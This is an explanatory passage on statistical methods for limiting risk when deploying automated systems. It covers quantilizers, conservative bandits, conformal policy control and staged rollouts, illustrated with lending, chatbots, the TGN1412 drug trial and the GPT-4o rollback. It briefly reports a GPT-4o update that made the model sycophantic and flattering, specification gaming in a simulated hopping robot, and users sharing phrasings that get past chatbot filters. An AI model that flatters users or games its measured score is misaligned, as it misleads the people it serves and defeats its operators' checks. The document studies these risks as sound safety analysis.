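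A budget of violations suits film recommendations, where the harm is a wasted evening. The same guarantee is much less attractive in the example Zhang and colleagues use to introduce the problem, a drug company that tests molecules on patients. A 30% tolerance over 50 molecules would allow the company to test 15 that have harmful side effects.

### When the threshold changes the people it meets

Some applicants may respond to a bank's lending rule by finding ways to lower their risk scores. Data collected under the old threshold then make a looser one look safer than it would be. The bound of Gibbs and Candès still holds, because it allows the data to react to the threshold in any way, but it covers only the long-run average.

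Li and colleagues aim to keep the expected loss within the tolerance at every threshold that the operator deploys. They start with a threshold that is completely safe. In their credit example, this means that staff review every application and the program approves none. The bank collects cases under that threshold and moves to the loosest new one for which

average loss at the new threshold, on current cases + allowance for sampling error + τ × change in threshold ≤ risk tolerance

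The last term on the left allows for people's reaction, and τ is the conservatism parameter. Suppose the tolerance is 0.3, τ is 1.4 and the sampling allowance is 0.04. Loosening the threshold by 0.15 uses up 1.4 × 0.15 = 0.21 of the tolerance, so the average loss on current cases can be at most 0.05. The bank then collects new cases, which already include the reaction to the first step, so the next allowance for people's reaction has to cover only the next step. The procedure stops when the steps become very small.

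The proof requires τ to be at least as large as the population's true sensitivity, the most the distribution of losses can shift per unit of change in the threshold. If it is, with a probability the bank chooses, every threshold along the way is safe and the last one is not much more cautious than necessary.

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a public credit dataset, adjusted so that half the applicants were serious defaulters. They simulated the reaction by having applicants lower their risk score by 0.3 if that was enough to win automatic approval. Under this rule, the sensitivity was at most 1.38. They used 2,000 cases per round, a tolerance of 0.3 and a 90% guarantee, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. When τ was above the true sensitivity, the procedure kept the loss within the tolerance, consistent with the theorem. A larger τ led to smaller steps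 and more rounds. Some values below the true sensitivity, such as 0.5 and 0.8, also gave a safe final threshold, although the theorem does not cover them.

The tolerance in this test was loose. The loss is approved defaulters as a share of all applicants, so it could not exceed 0.5 even if the program approved everybody. In a second test, Li and colleagues controlled the average of the worst 10% of losses, which is more relevant to rare, severe harm. This took 10,000 cases per round and a τ at least ten times the sensitivity, so any uncertainty about the sensitivity matters ten times as much. A real bank would also have to wait for loans to succeed or fail before each new round.

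### Can anyone know the sensitivity beforehand?

Li and colleagues knew how their applicants would react because they had written the rule for those reactions. They concede that the sensitivity is "typically unknown" and suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the field, then choosing a high enough τ.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* how much can depend on that estimate. They study an operator who retrains a system until it and the population have adjusted to each other. Their sensitivity, L, measures how much the data change relative to the change in the system. If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the number of cases needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the target error rate and a useful answer in every environment with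 that sensitivity. Some of those environments may be harmless, but the operator would need further knowledge to recognise them.

In the paper's lending example, L is the peak density of applicants' credit scores multiplied by the effect of receiving a loan on a person's probability of default. A bank can measure the density from applications before it changes anything. If the density is 3 and the effect is 0.1, L is 0.3 and the bank needs about twice as much data. If the effect is 0.3, L is 0.9 and the bank needs 100 times as much. If the effect is above one third, L is above 1 and there is no general guarantee. To measure the effect, somebody has to lend to people near the threshold and see whether they default, so the problem is circular again unless other lenders have already done this.

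The cost of manipulation gives a rough idea of sensitivity without deployment. Mahrous and Di Pietro show in a simple model that the reaction to a rule is inversely proportional to this cost. Paying off debts to improve a credit score is expensive, while rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, so a sensitivity estimate is probably more trustworthy for a bank than for a chatbot's filter. Small steps help less when reactions are sudden. If one user finds a phrasing that a slightly looser filter lets through and posts it online, thousands of others may copy it the same day.

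An operator who responds to this uncertainty by choosing a very large τ may get no improvement. If the procedure of Li and colleagues can't reach the requested precision with the available data, it returns its starting threshold, and the bank's staff keep reviewing every application.

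## Limiting departure from a policy known to be safe

The bank in the last example can always go back to having its staff review every application. Manual review is its reference policy, a way of acting whose risk the bank already accepts. Using a reference policy also produces records of which actions caused harm. If a new policy takes the same actions in different proportions, the operator can use those records to estimate the new policy's risk before deploying it.

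### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

Even without detailed records, an operator can limit a new policy's risk by limiting how far it departs from the old one. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed doing this with a "quantilizer", which starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the answers that experienced helpdesk staff would give to a question. It ranks these answers by estimated usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. It imitates the staff when *q* is 1, and as *q* approaches 0 it comes closer to always picking the answer with the highest estimate among those the staff might give.

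Let D(a) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) its cost, which must not be negative. Then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / *q*

expected cost under Q = sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ sum of D(a) × c(a) / *q* = (expected cost under D) / *q*

A quantilizer picks at random from the top-ranked fraction *q* of a trusted distribution of actions. This makes each action in that fraction at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, and every other action impossible, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. If the trusted distribution consists of staff answers, and 1 in 100,000 of them is harmful, then with *q* = 0.01 at most 1 in 1,000 of the quantilizer's answers will be harmful. The rate reaches that limit only if every harmful staff answer ranks in the top 1%.

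The operator can therefore set *q* without any data from the new system, by dividing the staff's rate of harm by the risk tolerance. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on harm. But the result depends heavily on the choice of trusted distribution, and ordinary quantilizers do badly when they have to act repeatedly. If harm requires three unusual actions in a row, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can make each action 100 times as likely and the whole sequence a million times as likely.

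The guarantee also depends on costs never being negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that it disappears if the effects missing from the usefulness estimate can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Large harms and large benefits could then cancel out in the trusted distribution, and the quantilizer might select mostly the harmful actions. An operator should therefore count harm separately instead of subtracting benefits from it.

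Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the measured score differed from the real goal. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. Programs that simply maximised the score did badly at the real goal in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to which the guarantee applied. The guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey had to approximate one by training neural networks on a limited number of human demonstrations.

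### A budget for losses

Another approach limits the total loss relative to the reference policy. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any time. They call this a "chicken-and-egg problem", since the company must experiment to find a better website but may lose too much by experimenting.

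The algorithm keeps a budget, which is the revenue earned so far above a required minimum. Suppose the current website earns 100 a day, and total revenue must always be at least 90 times the number of days so far. Each day with the current website adds 10 to the budget. A new version might earn nothing, which would use up 90, so the company can try it for one day after nine days with the current website. If later data show that the new version earns at least 80 a day, each further day of trial costs at most 10, the amount that one day with the current website adds.

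This caution slows the company's search for the best version. Wu and colleagues show that the extra loss is roughly proportional to 1/α, where α is the share of revenue that the company can risk, and that no algorithm can avoid a loss of this kind in the worst case. The algorithm requires the current website's revenue as an input, which is realistic after years of use, but a variant can estimate it while running.

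This avoids the circularity because the company knows before the first trial that a bad day can't cost more than that day's revenue. A budget of losses, like a budget of violations, makes less sense when the harm is an injury.

### Estimating a new policy's risk from old records

The quantilizer's limit assumes that the new policy favours exactly the actions that cause harm. Prinster and colleagues use the reference policy's records to check whether it does. Their method, conformal policy control, rests on importance weighting:

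average loss under the new policy = average, over the old policy's cases, of (new probability of the action / old probability of the action) × loss

Suppose a chatbot's reference policy gives detailed answers to 10% of requests and cautious answers to the rest. Its log has 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are detailed. Ten of the detailed answers were harmful and none of the cautious ones were, so the overall risk is 0.1%. A new policy would give detailed answers half the time. Each detailed answer in the log gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each cautious one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The operator can estimate the new policy's risk as 10 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.5% without running it or understanding why detailed answers cause harm.

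If the risk tolerance is 0.2%, the new policy is too risky, but something between the two policies may be acceptable. Prinster and colleagues create a range of intermediate policies by capping the likelihood ratio, which is the new probability of an action divided by the old one:

capped probability of an action = the smaller of (new probability) and (β × old probability), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

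The cap, β, is the conservatism parameter. In the chatbot example it has these effects:

| β | Detailed answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% (same as the reference policy) | 0.10% |
| 1.25 | 20% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 29% | 0.29% |
| 5 | 50% (same as the new policy) | 0.50% |

With perfect knowledge, the operator would choose β = 1.25. With only a log, the operator has to allow for error. The method adapts the weighted conformal rule described earlier, which assumes that the next case will have the largest possible loss, B. Since nobody knows the next action yet, the method also gives that case the largest possible weight. For each β, it calculates

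(sum of weight × loss over the log + largest possible weight × B) / (sum of weights + largest possible weight)

The procedure starts with a β low enough to reproduce the reference policy and raises it in steps until the result exceeds the tolerance. It then uses the previous β.

In the example, B is 1 and the search stops at a β of about 1.11, which allows detailed answers to 18% of requests instead of the ideal 20%. The allowance matters much more when the log is smaller. With 1,000 logged answers, one of them harmful, the method would allow almost no more detailed answers than the reference policy already gives.

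A quantilizer with the same tolerance could at most double the probability of any answer, so it would reach a similar result here. If harm were equally common among detailed and cautious answers, the quantilizer's limit would stay the same, but conformal policy control would estimate 0.15% for the new policy, including the allowance, and would adopt it in full.

Once the method has chosen β, the chatbot can produce answers from the capped policy by rejection sampling. It drafts an answer using the new policy and accepts it with probability β × old probability / new probability, or always if that figure is above 1. If it rejects the draft, it writes another. At β = 1.11, it accepts about 22% of detailed drafts and every cautious one, and needs 1.6 drafts per answer on average. The operator can change the tolerance later without retraining either model.

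### Why the search starts with caution

Estimating the risk of every candidate policy and deploying the boldest one that seems safe would be simpler but biased, even if each estimate is right on average. With many unsafe candidates, at least one will probably look safe by luck. If 20 bold policies are all slightly too risky and each has an independent 10% chance of looking safe, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Conformal calibration can fail for the same reason when losses are not monotone. Estimates for bolder policies also have larger errors, since they may depend on a few records with very large weights.

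Searching upwards from the reference policy reduces this bias, because an unsafe policy can't be chosen unless every more cautious one has passed too. It doesn't eliminate the bias. For a related method that tunes a threshold, Prinster and colleagues construct a set of three cases in which the same kind of search leads to an average loss of 1.5 times the tolerance. Their theorem for conformal policy control therefore includes an extra term:

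expected loss ≤ tolerance + max(tolerance, B − tolerance) × ε

Here ε measures instability, meaning how much the chosen β changes on average, relative to its own size, when one case in the log is replaced by another. The theorem and its application depend on these assumptions:

1. The reference policy's true risk is within the tolerance.
2. Losses lie between 0 and a known maximum, B.
3. Any action that one of the policies can take has a positive probability under the others.
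4. At least one β passes the test. The operator can check this, and if none does, the method falls back on the reference policy.
5. The operator knows the probability that each policy gives to each action, and the method uses exact weights.
6. Requests keep coming from the same distribution, and the same action in response to the same request has the same chance of causing harm as before.

The extra term can be large relative to a small tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.2%, B is 1 and ε is 1%, the bound is about 1.2%, or six times the tolerance. In the chatbot example, replacing a harmless record with a harmful one would change β by about a tenth. Such replacements are rare, so ε would be a few hundredths of a percent and the bound would stay close to 0.2%. The term matters more for small logs, where one record can decide the outcome.

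Prinster and colleagues point out that their method needs only the policy to change smoothly with β, which their definition of the cap ensures. Methods that tune a threshold instead need the loss to change smoothly with the threshold, and whether it does depends on an unknown environment.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Prinster and colleagues used the related threshold method, with no change of policy. They split a language model's answers to medical questions into separate claims and removed those with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average loss was within every target they tried. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more.

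In the second experiment, a program chose which data to learn from next, using datasets on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. The researchers declared some records off limits, and the program tended to select those, because they were unusual and its predictions for them were the most uncertain. With a tolerance of 20%, conformal policy control kept the rate of violations at the target while the program's prediction errors fell. In some cases the errors were lower than without any control.

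The third experiment was closest to the intended use. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulation of protein design, where many sequences are infeasible. The model's proposals became riskier with each round of training, and without control, more than 80% of them became infeasible. Conformal policy control limited that share while still allowing the quality of the sequences to improve. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

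Another test compared the method with a standard algorithm for constrained Bayesian optimisation, using a target violation rate of 40%. The standard algorithm exceeded the target at all three settings tested, while the version with policy control stayed well below it and found solutions that were about as good or better.

These results show that the method can convert a declared tolerance into a setting without trial and error, as intended. They provide little evidence about rare harm, because the tolerances for policy control ranged from 20% to above 60% and a violation only wasted a simulated trial. A chatbot with a tolerance of 0.1% would need far more data, and its operator would learn much less from each round.

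### A guarantee for the operator's own log

Like the basic conformal rule, the theorem limits only the average risk over possible logs, so an unlucky log can still lead to an unsafe policy. In the chatbot example, the expected number of harmful answers in a log is ten, but about one log in fifteen would contain five or fewer by chance. With five, the method would allow detailed answers to a third of requests, and the true risk would be 0.33%. The average over all possible logs would still be about 0.2%, because logs with more harmful answers than expected lead to policies that are too cautious.

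Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim to guarantee that in each round, the probability that the deployed policy's risk exceeds the tolerance is at most δ. With δ = 10%, an operator should expect the risk to exceed the tolerance in no more than two of 20 rounds.

One method adds an allowance to every candidate policy's estimated risk and rejects any candidate whose total exceeds the tolerance. It sets the allowance so that the largest underestimate of risk among all the candidates has only a probability δ of exceeding it. Since the allowance covers every candidate at once, the operator can pick any policy that passes, including the boldest, without introducing bias. If none passes, the operator uses a known safe policy.

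Nobody knows the distribution of the largest underestimate, so Guo and colleagues simulate it. They multiply each record's contribution to the estimation error by a random number, add up the results for each candidate, and note the largest total. Repeating this many times approximates the distribution.

The guarantee is only asymptotic. The simulated distribution approaches the true one as the number of rounds grows, but the theorem doesn't give a number of rounds after which the chance of failure is close to δ. Operators therefore have no formal high-probability guarantee for the first rounds, when they have the least experience with the new policies. Conformal policy control has a bound that holds from the first round, but only for the average.

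Other methods give high-probability guarantees with limited data. Learn then Test, for example, assumes that the records are independent and come from the same distribution. Guo and colleagues found it much more conservative than their own method on the medical questions, where that assumption held. It also doesn't apply when a system keeps learning from its own data, because each new policy depends on records that earlier policies collected, and those policies depended on still earlier records. Researchers call this feedback covariate shift.

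Feedback covariate shift also makes the weights difficult to calculate. In the first round, when all the records come from one fixed policy, the weights are the simple ratios used above. In later rounds, the exact weights involve every order in which the records could have occurred, and even 20 records have more than two quintillion orders. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights by treating all past policies as a single mixture, but their theorem doesn't cover this approximation.

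Guo and colleagues approximate the weights differently. They make a table of the probability that each policy gives to each recorded action, then rescale the table until each row and each column adds up to 1. The last row gives the weights for the new policy. The resulting errors were small in their tests.

They tested the high-probability method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock investment and safety questions for a language model. The tolerances were 4%, 10% and 10%, and δ was 10% for the first two tasks and 20% for the third. On all three tasks, the method had the lowest risk of the methods compared and kept it within the tolerance as often as intended. The cancer test began with only 50 cases and added 20 per round, so the method can work well long before the theory guarantees it. In the language-model test, however, the sequence of models was fixed in advance, so there was no feedback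 from the data to the policy.

The theory also requires that the set of candidates be finite and that every policy give every action at least some minimum probability. The policies that collect the data must also stabilize over time, which may be hard to achieve for a system whose operator keeps making large improvements.

### When more than the policy changes

Prinster and colleagues argue that, in a stationary environment, the only shift between the old records and the new deployment comes from the change in the agent's policy. How the world will respond to an action is unknown, but the agent can compute exactly how much more often it will take that action than before.

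Suppose users start asking the chatbot more dangerous questions, so that 3% of detailed answers are harmful instead of 1%. The capped policy's risk rises from 0.18% to 0.55%. The reference policy's risk also rises, from 0.1% to 0.3%. That is above the tolerance, so returning to the reference policy would no longer be safe enough. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may require recalibration and suggest statistical monitoring to detect them.

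An agent's policy can also change who uses the system or how they behave, by an unknown amount. A chatbot that gives more detailed answers may attract people who want dangerous details, just as a lending rule may change how applicants behave. The likelihood ratio corrects for the extra detailed answers but not for the new users. To correct for the new users, the operator would need to estimate how strongly users respond to the policy, which is another unknown fact about deployment.

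Conversations raise a similar problem, because each answer affects the next message. An operator can treat a whole conversation as one action, but then the ratios for the individual answers multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to give each of ten answers, the conversation has a ratio of 1,024, and the log may contain hardly any conversations like it. The cap still works, but it keeps the new policy much closer to the old one.

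### Actions that the old policy rarely took

Suppose the reference policy takes some action once in a million cases, and the new policy would take it once in a hundred. A log of 100,000 cases has about a 90% chance of not containing that action. Importance weighting alone would then assign no risk to the action, however dangerous it was.

The worst-case allowance deals with this. The action has a ratio of 10,000, so the next case could have that weight, and the allowance alone would be about 9%. To meet a tolerance of 0.2%, the method has to keep the largest weight below about 200, even if the log contains no harm. The capped policy can then take the action in at most 1 case in 5,000, so even if the action is always harmful, it adds at most 0.02 percentage points to the risk.

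This protects well but may remove most of the new policy's benefit. Another 100,000 cases would contain about 20 examples of the action, which later rounds could use. If the action turns out to be harmless, the operator can gradually allow more of it. If it is always harmful, collecting those examples would harm about 20 people, so the approach makes sense only where the operator can accept that number. In practice, the method estimates the largest weight from a sample, so it may miss an action that didn't occur in that sample.

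The capped policy can never take an action that the reference policy never takes, because the cap is β times the action's old probability, which is zero. The operator therefore can't use the method to introduce a tool that the old system didn't have. Carey explains in an analysis of quantilizers why some restriction of this kind is necessary. If a strategy can take actions outside the trusted distribution, evidence from that distribution places no limit on the possible loss.

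### Harm that appears late

The log only includes harm that someone has already recorded. If half of the ten harmful answers in the chatbot example take a year to cause damage, a log from last month will include only five of them. The operator will then choose a policy with a risk of 0.33%, as with the lucky log. But a larger log wouldn't help here, because it would be missing the same share of the harm.

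The operator can use only records old enough for any harm to have appeared. A long-established reference policy is useful because it may have years of such records, but with each new policy the operator has to wait for any harm to appear before the records are reliable. A protein designer may learn within days whether a sequence works, but the effects of medical advice can take years to show.

Delayed effects also make it harder to fall back on the reference policy. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the budget method to tasks in which actions affect later situations, and notes that choosing the reference policy may not add to the budget immediately. A cautious driver who takes over from a reckless one at high speed may still crash. The cautious driver's good record comes from the situations that cautious drivers normally get into, so it doesn't show that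 the driver is safe in all others.

### How the reference policy became trusted

The theorem's first assumption is that the reference policy's risk is within the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues say this is weaker than it looks, because any existing policy qualifies if its risk is low enough, and an operator who knows little can set a loose tolerance. A loose tolerance is reasonable when violations do little harm. When they do more, someone has to show that the reference policy meets a strict tolerance, and the usual evidence is that it has operated for a long time with little harm. The people who first deployed it had no such evidence, so they couldn't have used this method to set their own margin.

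Some policies can be known to be safe without a deployment record. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request can't give a harmful answer. But its log contains only refusals, and because it gives every other answer a probability of zero, the cap would never let a new policy do anything but refuse. The method needs a reference policy that occasionally does what the new policy would do more often, and such a policy carries some risk.

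A helpdesk may have years of acceptable answers written by staff before any chatbot existed, but calculating the weights requires the probability of each answer under the reference policy, and nobody knows the probability that a member of staff would write a particular sentence. An operator can instead train a model to imitate the staff and use it as the reference policy, because its probabilities are easy to calculate. But the staff's record doesn't establish that the imitation is safe, because the model may make mistakes that they never would. Before relying on the model, the operator has to find out how often it makes such mistakes, probably by letting it answer a small number of real requests under supervision.

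## Staged rollouts and limits on exposure

A staged rollout often starts with a new system handling a few real requests under supervision. Each stage limits exposure, meaning the number of people, actions or hours over which the system can do harm before its next review. An operator might give a new chatbot to 1% of users for a day, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone. After each stage, the operator uses a rule to decide whether to advance, hold or go back to the old version.

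The operator can guarantee something about each stage without knowing how often the system causes harm:

total harm in a stage ≤ number of people exposed × largest harm to any one of them

Suppose an AI shopping assistant can spend at most £50 of each user's money. If 1,000 people try it, they can lose at most £50,000 in total. The operator can work out this maximum without a slope limit, norm bound or calibration data, because the operator sets both the spending cap and the number of users.

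The inequality is useful only if the largest harm is small. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the largest harm to a user is death, so the inequality guarantees only that no more than 1,000 of 1,000 users will die. The harm also has to stay with the people exposed. If a chatbot helps one user break into a hospital's computers, patients who have never used it may suffer, and limiting the number of users doesn't limit how many patients are harmed.

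Stages protect later users only if the operator can see the harm before the next stage begins. If stages last a day and the harm takes months to appear, everyone will have the system before anyone notices. The operator must also be able to withdraw the system. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Even prompt withdrawal doesn't undo the first users' losses, so those losses must be repairable, like the wasted £50.

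### Choosing the size of the next stage

Many companies fix the rollout schedule in advance. Apple's App Store, for example, can release an update over seven days. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) object that a fixed schedule may expose too many people while the operator still knows little, or waste time when the results are already reassuring. Their framework, developed at Uber, adapts the schedule to the data.

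One part of it is a statistical test that keeps comparing users who have the new feature with an equal number who don't. If the test finds a significant worsening, it alerts the developers, and they or the system can turn the feature off. But the absence of an alert may only mean that there are too few data, so a separate algorithm decides how many more users to add. The version based on risk works like this:

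1. The engineers choose a measure, such as the share of users who place an order. They also choose a loss limit, C, such as 1,000 lost orders, and an acceptable probability of exceeding it, R, such as 10%.
2. They state a prior, which is an initial estimate of how much the feature will change the measure, with an uncertainty attached.
3. They turn the feature on for a small group, such as 1% of users, and measure the difference from the control group.
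4. The algorithm combines the prior with the measurements to get an estimated change per user, *m*, and its uncertainty, *s*.
5. It calculates the largest total number of users for which the probability of losing more than C is at most R. If R is 10% and the feature isn't clearly beneficial, this number is C / (1.28 × *s* − *m*).
6. It subtracts the users already exposed, and the remainder is the size of the next stage. The algorithm then returns to step 4 with the new data.

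Suppose C is 1,000 orders and the first stage shows no change, with an uncertainty of 1 percentage point. The algorithm then allows about 78,000 users in total. If the first stage shows a fall of 1 point with the same uncertainty, it allows about 44,000.

The algorithm never goes beyond half of all users. Zhao and colleagues base the last step, from 50% to 100%, on whether the test has enough data to detect the smallest worsening that the engineers care about. (The paper's formula for the percentage has the minimum and maximum swapped. Taken literally, it would never expose fewer than half.)

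C and R express a risk tolerance, so people have to choose them. The prior is a guess about the deployment, and it matters most at the beginning, when there are few measurements to correct it. Zhao and colleagues suggest tuning such parameters in simulations before the rollout, but whoever writes the simulation has to assume how harmful new features tend to be.

The experiments ran the algorithm 200 times on synthetic data and 200 times on records from a real rollout, with an artificial worsening added to the treated group. They compared it with two fixed schedules and with a "power-based" method, which exposes as many users as the statistical test needs to detect a given worsening.

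| Method | Runs over the loss limit, synthetic data | Runs over the loss limit, real data | Hours before detection, synthetic data | Hours before detection, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, slower | 5% | 12% | 63 | 58 |
| Fixed schedule, faster | 9% | 22% | 55 | 52 |
| Power-based | 7% | 14% | 57 | 54 |
| Risk-based | 10.05% | 12% | 52 | 44 |

The risk-based method came close to its 10% target on both datasets and detected the problem soonest. The 12% could be due to chance, given 200 runs. But the method also had a good prior. It assumed a worsening of 0.05, and the researchers added about 0.035 on average, so the test doesn't show how the method performs when an engineer's prior is too optimistic.

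### A budget for the whole release

Zhao and colleagues apply the 10% limit afresh at each stage, so over five stages the chance of exceeding the loss limit could in principle build up to 41%. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, divide a single tolerance among all the stages instead. Their algorithm has these steps:

1. The operator chooses a budget for the total loss and a tolerance δ, the acceptable probability of overspending it.
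2. The operator divides δ among the stages. With ten equal stages and a δ of 5%, each stage gets about 0.51%, because 0.9949 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.95. The operator can also hold back part of the budget for later stages.
3. The operator supplies a prior for the average result under the old version and under the new one, and an estimate of how much results vary between users.
4. Before each stage, the algorithm updates these estimates and works out how much of the budget the release has probably used. It has to estimate this from the control group, since nobody can observe what the treated users would have done with the old version.
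5. It solves a quadratic equation for the largest number of new users that keeps the probability of overspending within that stage's share of δ. It never treats more than half the users in a stage, and if no number is acceptable, it treats nobody.

If the model is right, the probability of exceeding the budget during the whole release is at most δ. The proof multiplies the probabilities of staying within the budget at each stage.

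The prior largely determines the size of the first stage. Suppose the budget is 500, results vary between users with a variance of 10, and each stage's tolerance is 0.51%. If the operator knows very little and gives both averages a prior variance of 100, the formula allows 13 users in the first stage. With a prior variance of 1, it allows 132. If the new version then loses 10 per user, the first operator loses 130 and the second loses 1,320, more than twice the budget. The prior variance therefore controls how conservative the rollout is, and the operator has to choose it before any data exist.

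Li, Mao and Bojinov recommend a very wide prior when the operator has no information. This is a sensible answer to the circularity, because too much caution makes the first stage small but doesn't prevent it. The operator still has to decide how wide the prior should be, and to take the first estimate of the variation between users from a similar experiment or a small pilot.

The algorithm exceeded its limit on harm in about 1.2% of simulated releases, against a tolerance of 5%. These simulations covered four kinds of data, including yes-or-no results and results with frequent extreme values, with 5,000 releases for each. The algorithm failed in a fifth simulation, in which the new version became more harmful at every stage. It predicts the next stage from earlier ones, so it kept underestimating the harm. The same thing could easily happen with a chatbot if careful users come first and attackers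 later.

The theory also assumes that one user's exposure doesn't affect another user's results, which is untrue if users share ways round a chatbot's safeguards.

### Harm too rare for a stage to reveal

Both algorithms were designed for losses that show up quickly in an average, such as missing orders. Suppose instead that a system seriously harms 1 user in 100,000, and an operator tries it on 10,000 users. There is about a 90% chance (0.99999 to the power 10,000) that none of them is seriously harmed. If the operator sees no serious harm and releases the system to a million people, about ten of them will suffer it.

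| Users in the stage | Expected number harmed | Chance that the stage shows no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% |

If a harm affects 1 in 100,000 users, the operator would have to expose about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and about three of them would probably be harmed. Capping the first stage at 10,000 users ensures only that no more than 10,000 people are harmed in that stage. That limit is too loose to be informative about a risk this rare. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, the same stage would produce about ten cases, and the operator could stop there. Staged rollouts are therefore good at catching common harms, but a stage with no observed cases is only weak evidence about rare ones.

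The ramp-up algorithms can't detect such cases because they rely on averages. If about 70% of users place an order, the difference in order rates between two groups of 10,000 has a random error of about 0.65 percentage points, which is 650 times larger than a harm rate of 1 in 100,000. Their measure of loss is also a net figure, so, as with quantilizers, benefits to many people can hide serious harm to a few. An operator who worries about serious injuries has to look for them individually and stop when one occurs.

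### The TGN1412 trial

Drug developers have staged exposure for decades by starting with a low dose in a few volunteers and increasing it gradually. In March 2006, staff at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, gave the antibody TGN1412 to people for the first time. It was meant to treat immune diseases and leukaemia by activating the immune system's T cells. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo.

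The dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, and monkeys had tolerated 500 times as much, 50 mg per kilogram. The usual calculation also made the dose look cautious. Adjusting the monkeys' dose for the difference in body size gives about 16 mg per kilogram for a human, and a tenfold safety factor reduces that to 1.6. The company's dose was 16 times lower than that.

The staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart. Suntharalingam and colleagues, who treated the men, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that all six developed a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. Their organs began to fail and they needed intensive care. All survived, though one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

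Symptoms typically began about an hour after an infusion, and by then the staff had dosed nearly everyone. If they had waited a day after each volunteer, they would almost certainly have stopped after the first reaction and spared the other five men. Staggering reduces the number of people exposed, but only a lower dose could have reduced the harm to each of them, including the first man.

The monkey tests couldn't have shown that a lower dose was necessary. Researchers later found that some of the T cells that reacted in the men carry CD28, a receptor that the same type of cell lacks in these monkeys. Testing more monkeys would therefore have given the same reassuring result, as more tests at low speed would in the two-worlds example.

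However, laboratory knowledge could have helped. The expert group that the British government appointed after the trial calculated that the starting dose would have occupied roughly 90% of the receptors the drug targets. It recommended that developers of such drugs start from the lowest dose expected to have any effect in humans, rather than from the highest dose that seems harmless in animals. It also recommended giving each drug to one volunteer first and waiting before treating the next.

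### A test that measured approval

A staged release can go wrong even when harm is common, as happened with OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began reversing it three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI described the evidence it had before the launch. Its offline tests generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who got the new version with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, and the company went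 ahead because of the positive results.

A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in a misleading result, because people tend to like flattery. The training had a similar weakness, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A rule for expanding a rollout works only if the harm shows up in the metric it uses, and in this case flattery may have improved the metric.

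The expert testers came closest to catching the problem, but they had no figures to weigh against the favourable statistics. OpenAI said it would let concerns about behaviour block future launches even when the measurements looked good, and would add an optional early testing phase for some users. The reversal took only about a day, but it couldn't undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

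### Limited releases in 2026

By 2026, companies were limiting access to their most capable models because they feared hackers would misuse them. In June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers that the US government had approved, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at carrying out attacks, and didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. But the company said it was phasing the release partly because the model could pose unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools.

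Hours later, Anthropic announced a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, also with government approval, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken two models offline only days after their public release to comply with a government order. A company that runs a model itself can therefore withdraw it quickly. Whether this withdrawal prevented much harm is disputed. The security expert Alex Stamos told reporters that he had reviewed research on one of the two models, Fable 5, and found no risks that other publicly available models didn't also pose. If he is right, attackers could have used those other models, and restricting one model would have achieved little.

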